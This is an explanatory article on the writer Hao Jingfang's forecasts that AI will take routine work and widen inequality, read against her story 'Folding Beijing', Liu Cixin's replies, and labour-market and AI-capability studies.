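# Hao Jingfang on AI, Routine Work and What People Should Do

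## Who is Hao Jingfang, and what does "Folding Beijing" say about automation?

Hao Jingfang (born 1984) is a Chinese science fiction writer and economist. She earned a physics degree in 2006 and an economics doctorate in 2013, both at Tsinghua University in Beijing, then joined the China Development Research Foundation, a nonprofit institute that does policy research and runs programmes for children in poor villages. By the end of 2017 she was deputy director of a research department there. She told Blair (2017), in *The force behind an ascending star*, that her job included studying how new technology will affect the job market. In August 2016 she became the first Chinese woman to win a Hugo Award, one of the main international prizes for science fiction, for her novelette "Folding Beijing". The award money went into Tongxing, a social enterprise she started in 2017 to bring science and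 art classes to children in poor provinces, according to Caixin Global's *Award-Winning Sci-Fi Writer Hao Jingfang Sets Her Sights Closer to Home* (2017). Li (2026), in *Sci-fi author embraces AI to bring stories to screen*, reported that Hao was in Shenzhen in April 2026 promoting screen adaptations of her novels and a project for educational desk robots.

Since the award, Hao has argued in essays and interviews that AI will take over routine work, meaning manual or mental work that follows steps someone could write down and repeat. She calls this "programmatic, repeatable work". She fears the result will be stratification, the division of a society into layers with unequal income, time and opportunity and little contact between them. Hao wrote "Folding Beijing" before she made these arguments, in three days in December 2012, and posted it free on a Tsinghua University server. Nobody in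 the story mentions AI, and its automation consists of robots, driverless vehicles and a chemical process for rubbish. But it already contains an argument about what a government might do with people whose labour it no longer needs.

### How the city folds

In *Folding Beijing*, published by Uncanny Magazine in Ken Liu's English translation, three populations take turns living on the same ground. When a turn ends, the buildings bend, break into blocks and pack themselves away. First Space has one side of the ground to itself, while Second and Third Space share the other, and the ground flips over to change which side is on top. Between turns, people sleep in beds that release a sleeping gas. The cycle takes forty-eight hours.

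| | Population | Turn on the surface | Hours in every 48 | A wage mentioned in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Space | 5 million | 6 a.m. to 6 a.m. | 24 | about 100,000 yuan a week (half-time assistant to a bank president) |
| Second Space | 25 million | 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. | 16 | about 100,000 yuan a month (student on an internship) |
| Third Space | 50 million | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | 8 | 10,000 yuan a month (waste worker) |

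Five million people thus have the ground for as long as the other seventy-five million together, and someone in Third Space is awake for at most one hour in six, always at night. (Rojas, in *Folding Time*, a chapter on the novelette in a history of Chinese labour, gives Third Space ten hours and makes three-fifths of its people trash collectors. The story's own numbers come to eight hours and two-fifths.)

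Lao Dao, the main character, is one of twenty million waste workers. He is forty-eight and has sorted rubbish for twenty-eight years, from eleven at night to four in the morning. He stands at a conveyor belt, scraping food off plastic bowls and picking out glass bottles as fast as he can. This work, "repetitive drudgery" in the translation, is about as routine as work can be. The shift leaves him three waking hours for everything else.

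He has a foster daughter, Tangtang, whom he found outside the waste station, and he wants to send her to a kindergarten that teaches music and dance. If he skips his morning meal for a year, he will save enough for two months of fees. The fees work out at about 18,000 yuan a month, nearly twice what he earns. So he agrees to smuggle a love letter from a student in Second Space to a woman in First Space. He will be paid 200,000 yuan if he brings back a reply.

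### Why people still sort the rubbish

The errand ends with Lao Dao hiding at a banquet for the folding city's fiftieth anniversary. An official in charge of city operations gives a speech about the recycling economy, and Lao Dao recognises the slogans from the walls of his workplace. The screen behind the lectern shows Beijing from the air at all hours of the day, but not the place where he works.

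After the speech, Wu Wen, whose wife was to receive the letter, takes the official aside. He has seen equipment that dissolves all the rubbish in a chemical solvent and then extracts the reusable material in bulk. He claims it is clean and very economical. When the official asks whether the solvent is safe, Wu Wen admits that the current version pollutes a little, though the makers should soon be able to reduce that. The official's objection is that the process needs no workers. He asks what Wu Wen would do with the tens of millions of people who would lose their jobs, and goes back to his table. A secretary stays behind to console Wu Wen, explaining that employment is the first concern and that others have suggested such technology before.

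The technology is not new, and the city deliberately does without it. Lao Dao has overheard this but can't tell whether it is good or bad for him.

He gets the reasoning later, over leftovers, from Lao Ge, a man born in Third Space who rose through the army and now directs the agency that organises official events in First Space. Lao Ge's argument runs as follows:

1. Labour gets dearer and machinery gets cheaper, until at some point a machine costs less than a worker.
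2. Employers switch to machines. Output grows, and unemployment grows with it. Printing money did not help, because the economy "refused to obey the Phillips curve", the supposed rule that unemployment falls when inflation rises.
3. Job protection and better welfare make labour dearer still, so employers hire even fewer people.
4. Doing without automation is no way out, since a country needs it to grow. The farms and factories outside the city already run with almost nobody in them.
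5. Europe cut everyone's working hours to share out the jobs that were left. In Lao Ge's opinion this drained the life from its economy.
6. Beijing's answer, which Lao Ge thinks better, was to cut "the time a certain portion of the population spends living" and to fill the hours that remain with work.

Lao Ge does not explain why sleep should help with unemployment, but the reason may be that a five-hour shift fills most of an eight-hour day, so it takes little work to keep a person occupied. Europe shortened the working day and left people with free time, while Beijing takes away the free time as well, and only from those at the bottom.

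Lao Ge says a second advantage is that the poor barely notice inflation, because the new money the state prints goes to people who can get loans and the price of basic necessities hardly moves. The prices in the story fit this. A morning meal in Third Space costs about 100 yuan, while a dish at the First Space banquet might cost 10,000 to 40,000, or one to four months of Lao Dao's pay.

On this account, Lao Dao's job is a form of welfare paid as a wage. Machines could do it, as they do comparable work throughout the richer parts of the city, where robots wait at table, guard the park and clean up after the dancing, and the supermarket has no clerks. People in the lowest-earning layer still do the most mechanical work because the government wants them to have something to do. Lao Ge's economics has a gap. He rejects welfare because it raises the cost of labour, but if the solvent really is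 cheaper, sorting by hand has a cost too, and he never says who bears it. The arrangement looks affordable only as long as wages in Third Space stay very low and its people ask for little else. Keeping them asleep and out of sight presumably helps with both.

The official who saves the jobs also shows little concern for the people who hold them. A few hours later he delays the city's turning so that staff can put a corrected declaration into some three thousand folders, and then reverses it because Wu Wen has left a data key in the banquet hall. Lao Dao is climbing through the gap in the ground at the time, and it closes on his leg. In an interview published with the story, Uncanny Magazine's *Hao Jingfang*, Hao called this mixture of compassion and indifference a mark of paternalistic government in China, old and new. In her account, those in power weigh competing interests and look for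 a middle course, but they see the people at the bottom as numbers to move from one column to another.

### The street market and the conference

Hao based the refusal of the machine on a real exchange. She told Uncanny Magazine that at a conference on environmental management, someone suggested sorting Beijing's rubbish automatically. An official replied that all of it went to a particular place in Hebei, the province that surrounds the capital, where it gave tens of thousands of people work, and asked how they would live without it. The novelette keeps the exchange almost unchanged but multiplies the number of jobs by roughly a thousand.

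The three spaces have a different origin. In the same interview, Hao traced them to a crowded, dirty street market where she was shopping one morning, and to the thought that Beijing's groups led separate lives and rarely even met. She counted herself and her friends in Second Space. She told the Shanghai newspaper reporter 乐 (2016), in *『折叠』社会阶层的存在*, that she lived on the city's edge and talked with the people downstairs about money, illness and their faraway children. A few hours later she would be at work, at conferences for the heads of very large companies, who went from one five-star hotel to the next and thought about the poor in terms of figures. "This kind of separation left strong impression in my heart," she said to Chen, in *Exclusive with Hugo Award Winner Hao Jingfang "Folding Beijing*. Caixin Global reports another prompt, a taxi driver who complained about how hard it was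 to get a daughter into school. The accounts are compatible, since the separation inspired the city and the driver's trouble looks like the source of Lao Dao's motive.

Automation was only one part of what Hao had in mind in "Folding Beijing". According to 乐, Hao found that Chinese readers mostly saw a story about class, while some foreign readers asked what would happen to workers once machines had replaced them.

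Rojas is among the readers who think the story is about class. In the 2010 census Beijing had nearly nine million migrant workers, almost half its population, and the household registration system kept most of them largely outside the social safety net. Rojas also cites research in which people who had moved from the countryside to Chinese cities earned more than those who had stayed behind but were less happy. Part of the reason may be that villagers don't see richer people every day. On this reading, folding the city keeps the poor close enough to be useful while preventing them from comparing themselves with the rich. One character warns Lao Dao that a visit to First Space will make his own life seem pointless. But the story doesn't fully support this reading, because Lao Dao makes the comparison and feels neither envy nor resentment as he sits by a lake in First Space, waiting for the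 ground to turn. He then goes back to work.

Hao deliberately left a revolt out of "Folding Beijing." She told Uncanny Magazine that rebellion was a cliché of the genre and that nobody in the story is the source of the injustice. She compared the characters to actors on a tilted stage who are busy with love, family and money, while only the audience can see the tilt.

### A history of inequality

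Hao's aim is clearest in *I Want to Write A History of Inequality*, a 2016 essay written between the Hugo nomination and the award. She wrote that "Folding Beijing" was just one of many ways of thinking about inequality, and not the most important one. She hoped to write a book one day about humanity's war against inequality, which has lasted several thousand years and which humanity has so far kept losing. Her main example is land. Chinese dynasties distributed it and passed laws to stop the rich from buying up small farms, but by the middle of each dynasty the large estates were back. If the rulers had kept the estates from returning, Hao argued, the country would have stayed with small, inefficient household farms. The silver-haired official in "Folding Beijing" faces much the same trade-off. He gives up the efficient machine in return for full employment, and the city's layers stay as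 they are.

In the essay, Hao also recalls trying as an undergraduate to fit the curve of American household incomes to formulas from physics, among them the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which describes how speeds or energies spread among the particles of a gas. If the formula fitted, inequality might be as natural as heat, "so natural it led to despair". Two years after the essay, she told Zong (2018), in *Chinese Science Fiction Beyond Politics*, that the theory behind the novelette was the Hamiltonian, the expression for a system's total energy. If the megacity is treated as such a system and expands to its limit, the energy ends up very unequally divided among the three spaces.

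This is better taken as a metaphor than as a result. Hao gives no equation and doesn't say what would count as energy in a city, and two curves can have the same shape for different reasons. She told Zong that people can still make stratification worse or soften it, and that complete equality will never come but fairer opportunities can. Her examples of softening it in the 2016 essay are the foundation's village kindergartens and its nutrition programme for poor children, which became national policy. She wrote that her colleagues at the foundation could touch First Space but chose "to cheer on Third Space".

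### A possible city and a forecast

At the award ceremony in Kansas City, Hao said the story raised a possibility for how people might face "the challenges of automated production, technological advances, unemployment and economic stagnation", according to Wong's *Chinese sci-fi writer beats Stephen King for top fiction prize*. In Wong's account, she called the folded city a solution that might seem "a little dark" but was neither the best outcome nor the worst, since its people do not starve and its young are not sent to war. She hoped it would not become real. Newspapers reported her wording differently. *Female sci-fi writer wins Hugo accolade* (Mei, 2016) has her saying that the future in the story is "brighter than we thought", which makes more sense alongside her remark about starvation and war.

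The word "solution" can also mislead. The rulers of the invented city have settled on this solution, but Hao does not recommend it. She told Uncanny Magazine that she wasn't trying to answer what to do about inequality. In *Travelling in China Feels Like Transferring Between Different Ages*, she described science fiction to Meili as "a mental experiment" in which the writer adjusts the settings of a society and watches how people react, much as a chemist studies one gas separately from the rest of the air.

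Her forecasts about jobs in the real world differ from the story. In August 2017 she said on Chinese television that "AI takes our jobs; people can't find proper work", while people in the AI business and other creative people may gain much more, as CGTN's *Hugo Award winner Hao Jingfang* reported. In "Folding Beijing" the waste workers have jobs because somebody refused to automate their work. Wong's summary, in which robots replace low-skilled workers, fits the empty farms and factories outside the city but not Lao Dao. The gap between social layers widens in both the story and her forecast, and by the summer of 2017 Hao (2017), in *Education must foster creativity*, was calling automation the most important cause.

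## Why does Hao expect AI to take routine work and widen inequality?

Hao made her case in two short pieces in 2017, an essay for the World Economic Forum in June and the CGTN interview in August. She gave no data and did not number the steps of her argument, but they connect as follows.

1. Automation has already widened the gap between rich and poor. In June, Hao also listed globalisation, the financial system and political policies as causes, but she ranked the replacement of workers by machines above them.
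2. AI will increasingly take over routine work, and the new jobs will need much more creative thinking (June).
3. People in AI and other creative people gain while others fail to find proper work, so joblessness and inequality "intertwine", as she told CGTN in August.
4. Welfare can help the losers survive, but it "cannot help create hope" (June). Hao puts her faith in education instead.

The first step is hard to check. A year earlier, Hao did not mention machines in her essay on the history of inequality. The great estates of dynastic China grew without them, so her claim can only be about why the gap has widened recently. The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a weaker claim. In remarks to the Guardian that MIT News summarised, he called AI "a major driver in the increase in inequality". Showing that automation is the "most important" cause, as Hao says, requires weighing it against globalisation.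 That is difficult because a firm with expensive workers can either buy a robot or move the factory abroad.

The third step assumes that people who lose repeatable jobs can't simply move into the creative ones. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, observed in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* (July 2024) that the people who get the new, more skilled jobs are usually not the ones who lost the old jobs, and may not even belong to the same generation. Many who lost jobs move to less productive industries, where the work is worse paid and less formal. If that is what Hao meant by lacking proper work, her forecast could come true without mass unemployment.

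Hao also co-authored a milder forecast in a 2018 report on automation in Chinese manufacturing. The report concluded that many jobs would disappear but that China could get through the disruption with careful management and retraining, according to China Money Network's *China Faces Challenges To Succeed In Fundamental Research Due To Short-Term Thinking* (2018).

### Liu Cixin's replies

On 17 November 2017 Hao put her worries to Liu Cixin, the author of *The Three-Body Problem*, in a live conversation on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. 李 (2017) covered the conversation for the Global Times in *听刘慈欣郝景芳畅想AI时代*. Liu thought that the media had greatly exaggerated the near-term effects of AI and that machines as intelligent as people were still very far off, but he added that people might be underestimating the long-term effects.

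When Hao asked about jobs, she cited the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who, as she put it, expected more than 90% of people to end up in a "useless class". That number may not be Harari's. In *The rise of the useless class*, an excerpt from the book Hao was citing, Harari (2017) uses the term for people who are "not merely unemployed" but unemployable, and gives no share of the population. The nearest figure is a 2013 estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47% of American jobs were at high risk within twenty years.

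Harari's reasoning also differs from Hao's. He holds that organisms are algorithms, so a machine could in principle do anything a person does, including make art. He also argues that an AI doesn't have to match a whole person to take a job. A cardiologist uses only a narrow range of human abilities, and the AI needs to be better only at those. Hao predicts that creative people will come out ahead, but Harari's argument gives no reason to think they are protected.

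Liu replied that the worry rests on an old arrangement in which everyone must work to earn a living and a place in society. He said that no scientific law requires this and that a future society could let people live without working. This is a good answer to the concern that people who lose their jobs will lose their livelihoods, but Liu doesn't explain who would change the arrangement or why they would agree to. Harari feared that wealth and power might collect in the hands of a tiny elite that owned the algorithms, and such an elite would need some reason to share.

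Cai has proposed more specific changes. He wants China to build a welfare state quickly, with benefits for everyone, because it is getting harder to tell who has lost a job to AI and who is "lying flat", a Chinese phrase for opting out of the struggle to get ahead. He also suggests widening the definition of employment. An aspiring writer who has published nothing counts as jobless today, but a society that could afford it might count the writing as work and pay for it. Such a job would be welfare paid as a wage, like Lao Dao's in "Folding Beijing", except that the writer would have chosen it.

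On inequality, Hao said that some people would adapt easily to the new age and others would fail to keep up. Liu partly agreed. He said that once machines had taken the simple, repetitive work, jobs would demand a level of education, intelligence and creativity that not everyone can have, though he expected machines to copy creativity too in the end. He described the resulting inequality as being at a higher level, in which even the poorest might live as only the rich can now.

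That may well be true, but Liu was talking about how much people have, and stratification, the gap between them, would remain. Even if growth gives everyone a better flat, it can't give everyone a place at the best school. Lao Dao earns enough to eat but can't afford the kindergarten.

The kindergarten may also explain what Hao meant by hope. She didn't define the word, but her essay goes straight from hope to education, so she probably meant a real chance that you or your children will do better than you are doing now. Liu's replies don't offer that chance. Harari saw a related difficulty in keeping people occupied and content if machines can feed everybody. His bleak suggestion was drugs and computer games.

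Hao's remark about welfare is too sweeping, though. Her foundation's programmes for poor children are a form of welfare, and in 2016 she wrote that steady work of that kind would "bring hope of change". A monthly payment that doesn't improve people's chances may not give them hope, but Cai (2026) argues in *Skills and creativity at a premium in era of AI* that social security can give workers the time they need to retrain.

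### What economists mean by routine

Hao's second step is the easiest to test, because labour economists have worked with a similar idea for two decades. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes their "task approach", which treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks. On this view, technology replaces people in some tasks and makes them more productive in others, and it affects jobs and wages through how employers then recombine the tasks. A task is routine if someone can spell out the steps fully enough for a machine to follow them. It needn't be dull or badly paid. Bookkeeping is mostly routine. Truck driving is monotonous, but in 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave it as an example of work that nobody could automate in the foreseeable future. Harari cites this as a failed prediction, since Google and Tesla were building self-driving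 vehicles ten years later.

Self-driving cars and language models learn from examples, so nobody has to write the steps down first. This weakens the old test. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, suggest a different one. AI may replace codified knowledge, which has been written down and digitised and makes up the core of formal education, while it complements the tacit knowledge people pick up through experience. A junior programmer's work is mostly safe under the old test, because every program is a little different, but at risk under the new one, because so much code and so many explanations of code are online.

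Estimates of which jobs are exposed to AI have shifted in the same way. Frey and Osborne put the chance of automation by 2033 at 96% for chefs, 94% for waiters and 88% for construction labourers. Zhang (2025), in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Our Work?*, ranked Chinese occupations by how much of the work a language model can do. Accountants, auditors, editors, sales engineers and programmers ranked near the top, while restaurant chefs ranked near the bottom with cleaners, porters and dishwashers.

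Cooking changed little between the two estimates, but they cover different machines, and neither measures actual job losses. They do suggest that language models threaten office jobs before kitchen jobs. This fits Hao's formula, since accounting is repeatable work too, but it would surprise a reader whose picture of automation came from Lao Dao's conveyor belt.

### Who has lost work so far

Evidence from before chatbots supports Hao fairly well. In *Automation Exposure, Occupational Mobility, and Income Inequality in China*, Niño Zarazúa and Wang (2026) used a national survey that followed the same people from 2014 to 2022, and scored each person's occupation by how routine its tasks were. People in more routine occupations had lower incomes. SOAS's *How automation is reshaping social mobility in China* adds that workers in analytical, technical or interpersonal jobs had much better prospects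 of moving up. This is close to Hao's third step. But the income losses were larger among older and more educated workers, which doesn't fit the idea that the educated gain while the rest fall behind.

China has no public payroll record like America's for the years since, so Chen and colleagues used 752.6 million job advertisements posted on five recruitment platforms between January 2022 and June 2026. They extracted a catalogue of 44,479 tasks from the advertisements and scored each task's exposure, meaning how much of it a language model could take over. Occupations made up mostly of exposed tasks lost a good deal of their share of the advertisements. The exposed tasks declined more slowly (a slope of −0.83, against −1.33 for the occupations) because they also appear in jobs that employers still advertise. Since late 2023, the mix of advertised tasks has shifted slightly towards hands-on,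 on-site work.

Some of the detail on production workers contradicts Hao's division, because the better-paid jobs are more exposed to language models. Tasks in the worst-paid advertisements score about 0.17 for exposure, while those in the best-paid ones, which involve quality documentation and coordination rather than assembly, score about 0.48. Accounting fits Hao's forecast better. Core bookkeeping makes up 68% of the tasks mentioned in the lowest wage band but 49% in the highest, where compliance and data analysis have a larger share. The better-paid jobs also more often require a harder certificate. If the bookkeeping jobs disappear and the others remain, junior accountants will have more to learn before they qualify for one.

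However, job advertisements don't directly measure employment, and Chen and colleagues warn that a weak economy could explain the pattern as well as AI could. The cause is also hard to determine in individual cases. Chan and Fu (2026), in *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, describe a Beijing programmer whose boss asked whether AI could soon replace people in coding. Two weeks later, the programmer and about 160 colleagues lost their jobs. The boss's question suggests AI may have been a cause, but companies also lay people off when business is bad.

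The best count of actual jobs comes from the United States, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records from ADP for a fixed set of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. So there is no sign of general job loss, let alone of a useless class.

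Young workers are the exception. Among those aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The decline among young workers comes mostly from firms hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing them, and base pay has hardly changed.

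Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks once they allow for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Two findings support AI as the explanation. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which counts against interest rates, the most obvious alternative explanation.

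Other studies have produced different results. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) cites a survey of Danish workers in eleven occupations, which found that AI raised productivity but had no significant effect on earnings or hours. It also cites work by Johnston and Makridis, who found that wages and employment rose in the more exposed sectors, particularly for young and highly educated workers. That is nearly the reverse of the ADP result. Both studies are older than the latest payroll figures and may have missed part of the change, but they are a reason not to treat the American numbers as settled.

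If the American pattern is real, Hao was right about which tasks AI would take over but less right about whom this would hurt. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI is taking over the checkable, step-by-step work that used to justify hiring beginners, which is close to what Hao meant by routine work. But these beginners are often graduates in skilled occupations. Experience seems to protect their older colleagues, and it is hard to get without a first job. Hao's 2017 argument leaves experience out, so this could produce stratification in a way she didn't describe. Cai, who also expects AI to widen income gaps, points out that language models have already erased the premium some degrees used to command.

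### Creative work for hire

Employment figures lag behind what the technology can do, because firms take time to reorganise. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures ability directly, on the kind of work that Hao expected to be safer. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from freelance platforms, in 23 categories including architecture, product design, animation and game development. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its result with the professional's. The agent scores only if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

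In October 2025 the best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best score of 15.8% by mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% in November 2026. Some of the rise comes from better equipment, because the Center for AI Safety gave the agents in the mid-2026 tests professional design software and a second AI to criticise their drafts. Even so, such a large rise in thirteen months is evidence against the idea that design work is out of AI's reach.

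The AI's successes also don't match the division between routine and creative work. In the mid-2026 results, projects that took people longer were no harder for the AI. It finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but it could not transcribe music, which a trained musician can do quickly and which is surely more mechanical than making digital art.

The index is a limited test of Hao's forecast. It leaves out work that involves dealing with a client or being somewhere in person, and its briefs already specify what to make, so the AI only has to carry them out. Most attempts still fail. In one of the mid-2026 examples, a model was asked to replace the stone in an engagement ring with one of another cut. Its design looked good at first, but the evaluators found a problem with the prongs. The costs are getting close, however. The Center allowed that model up to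 $150 a project, while the median job had cost $200 when a person did it.

Hao seems to have changed her view since 2017 of who is safe from AI. *郝景芳用AI写书没问题，该追问的是这三件事* (职场人类学实验室, 2026), a column on working life, quotes an interview in which she said that AI can reach 90 points in every field but can't replace the people who reach 99. The safe group is now people who are exceptionally good at whatever they do, rather than people who do creative work. This fits the freelance results better, but it makes her forecast much harsher. The column interprets her remark to mean that only the top 10%, or even the top 1%, of any field will live well.

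The column also describes a kind of inequality missing from Hao's 2017 argument. The best AI costs money, so creators who can pay for it get better results than those who can't, and established creators also have publishers and audiences. Two equally talented writers could therefore have very unequal success, and teaching both to be more creative would not close that gap.

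## Which human strengths does Hao think will last, and can schools teach them?

Hao's fullest answer is *The Other Shore for Humans* (人之彼岸), a book of six stories and two essays first published, according to Goodreads, on 20 November 2017. In the first essay she considers how far off superintelligence is, and in the second how people should learn in an age of AI. Across the book and interviews she gave around that time, she names four human strengths: creativity, empathy, aesthetic judgement and wide-ranging understanding. She gives much clearer reasons for thinking that machines lack empathy than for thinking they lack the other three.

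### Creativity and feeling

In June 2017 Hao wrote that new jobs would need much more creative thinking, but she did not explain why a machine couldn't supply it. A possible reason comes from RADII's *I Believe in the Individual*, an undated interview from soon after her Hugo Award, in which she called creativity "the process by which you express your feelings". This suggests that a machine without feelings would have nothing to express, though Hao didn't draw that conclusion herself. She also said that feelings form as people take in information from outside, and that creative work comes from processing this information, sometimes for a very long time. That fits the conclusion badly, because the training of a language model might be described in much the same way.

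Hao's definition of creativity is also very broad. She counts arranging her office as creative, and she told RADII that anyone who has a feeling and can convey it has creativity. But employers don't pay for that kind of creativity. Her forecast about jobs needs a narrower definition, such as producing something new that other people find useful, and a machine might do that without feeling anything.

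Hao makes a more explicit case for empathy. Huang (2024) translates parts of both essays in *Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other*. In the second, Hao wrote that AI can take over data analysis jobs but "cannot replace people who can understand the inner emotions of others". In the first, she reasoned that human emotions are biochemical and depend on hormones, so it "may be difficult" for a machine made purely of electronic information to respond in a similar way. In May 2018 she told Zong that comparing people with AI helps us notice qualities we have neglected, including compassion, empathy, self-awareness and free will.

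A step is missing between the two essays, from not having emotions to not understanding them. If Hao's point about hormones is right, a machine would not feel grief. But it might still understand emotions, just as a doctor can recognise a kind of pain she has never had. It could notice that someone is grieving and find the right words.

Hao put this problem into one of the stories, "The Problem of Love". In the preface, she says it is about whether AI could understand a person's inner emotions through an external indicator. Chen Da is a humanoid robot and butler to the family of Lin An, the AI engineer who invented him. He monitors the family's bodies and works out from the statistics who is frustrated, angry or depressed. Lin An's daughter, Caomu, thinks of him as her most reliable companion. One night, in a bad mood, she goes to his room to chat and sees that he has opened his chest and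 is taking out the batteries. When she asks whether he has emotions, he replies that he has many embedded modules but none of the primitive reflexes that come from glands. He regards emotion as a defect that interferes with reasoning.

Caomu is disillusioned because Chen Da can't be attached to her. Separately, the critic Ban Wang, whom Huang cites, thinks Chen Da misreads her moods, because bodily measurements leave out the family history and culture that give a mood its meaning.

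### Taste and breadth

Aesthetic judgement is the least documented of the four strengths. Hao came closest to discussing it when she told RADII that she doesn't like to separate artistic creation from the person, and that the top artists all base their work on life. Her example was the dancer Isadora Duncan. If she is right, a machine has no taste of its own because it hasn't lived. Judgement became more prominent later. In the headline of the Yangcheng Evening News's *专访郝景芳* (2026), AI provides only the food market, and the cooking is still up to people.

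People could also lose their taste if they don't use it. In the 2026 column, 职场人类学实验室 blames the spread of pre-cooked restaurant meals on diners who can no longer tell the difference. The writer expects good writing to reach only a few people once AI writing is common.

The evidence for wide-ranging understanding comes mostly from what Hao admires and teaches. She told RADII that she admired the scholars of ancient China because they wrote poetry, painted, taught and served as officials, whereas Western artists tend to perfect one skill. Her courses for children also mix science, the humanities, art and social knowledge. None of this explains why a machine would lack breadth, and it is hard to think of a reason, since a language model is trained on more subjects than any scholar could study. People may keep an advantage in knowing which parts of that knowledge matter to them, but that is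 closer to judgement than to breadth.

### Not yet, or never?

Liu Cixin partly agreed in November 2017. According to 李, he said that in the fairly near future people would need to innovate and make full use of the emotional intelligence that AI lacks. He objected only to the idea that this would last. He argued that creativity and emotional intelligence are activities of the brain, which obeys the same natural laws as everything else, including AI, so in the distant future AI will be able to do everything a brain does and almost nothing will be unique to humans.

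Hao can hardly dispute the part about natural laws, because she told RADII that she is an atheist and believes the universe evolved on its own. Liu's last step is the weak point, because digestion also obeys natural laws, but a computer model of a stomach doesn't digest anything. Huang compares Hao's view to that of the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer can model the brain events that produce a visual experience without having the experience.

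Some activities, though, are more like arithmetic than digestion. A computer that models addition correctly really does add. Thinking up a plot or working out that a friend is upset may well be like this, because the result is what matters. Liu's argument is therefore fairly strong for creativity in the narrow sense and for understanding other people's emotions, but much weaker for having emotions, which Hao's remark about hormones addresses.

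Hao doubts that electronic machines can feel, but her phrase "may be difficult" leaves open the possibility that one could. She states without qualification or time limit that AI cannot replace people who understand others. She arranged her stories roughly from the near future to the distant one, and even the superintelligent machines in them have no emotions and see no need for them. "Immortality Hospital" comes closest to an exception. Its main character, who has emotions, turns out to be a clone whose brain matured under the guidance of a computer chip. But his brain is living tissue, so he is not evidence that a purely electronic machine could have emotions.

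Hao was more worried about people changing. In the first essay, as Huang translates it, she feared they would come to believe that data records can represent everything about a person, resulting in "humans resembling artificial intelligence". This has happened in her story "Humanity's Island", where a global network called Zeus gives citizens brain implants that make them cleverer and suppress their emotions. Hao therefore thinks that people could give up these strengths even if no machine ever acquires them.

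### Ideas and proofs

Several studies have since compared people with AI at divergent thinking, which means producing many possible ideas. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 100,000 people on a task of naming ten words as different in meaning as possible. Some models beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people, taken together, beat every model, and the top tenth did so by a wider margin. This resembles Hao's remark in 2026 that AI reaches 90 points but can't replace people who reach 99. However, the models were from the GPT-4 generation and are now old, and a list of unrelated words is of little use.

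Research ideas are a more realistic test. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than a hundred language processing researchers to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts each spend over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When reviewers saw the finished projects, ratings fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The AI was better at producing ideas that looked promising than ideas that worked. This suggests that people were better than at least the models of 2024 at convergent thinking, which means narrowing many ideas down to the one that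 works.

AI has done far better in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

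Generations of mathematicians had failed to find a proof, so finding one was not routine work. The result refutes the idea that AI can't be creative in the narrow sense. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable field for AI, because a computer can check each step of an argument but can't check a novel or a marriage proposal in the same way. A proof also doesn't express anybody's feelings, so Hao could say that it isn't creativity as she defined it to RADII, but then her definition wouldn't help predict which jobs will last.

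Zheng Yuanjie, a Chinese children's author, doesn't expect fiction to be safe either. Qilu Evening News's *郑渊洁称作家会被AI取代* (2026) reports that Zheng asked AI for a story, wrote a rival one and admitted defeat. Zheng expects AI to replace the great writers in particular, because it has all their works, while Hao considers them the safest. Zheng thinks imagination and the ability to ask good questions will matter then. One author's verdict on one pair of stories isn't much evidence, though.

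### Sounding empathic

Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four experiments with 556 participants for *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert human crisis responders*. The participants read about people's personal experiences and compared replies written by AI and by humans. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when the humans were trained crisis responders and even when participants knew which replies came from AI. However, the participants were judging replies to other people's troubles, not their own.

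*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote replies to the participants' own troubles, but the researchers attributed some of the replies to a person. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, where it matters most whether someone actually feels what the reply expresses.

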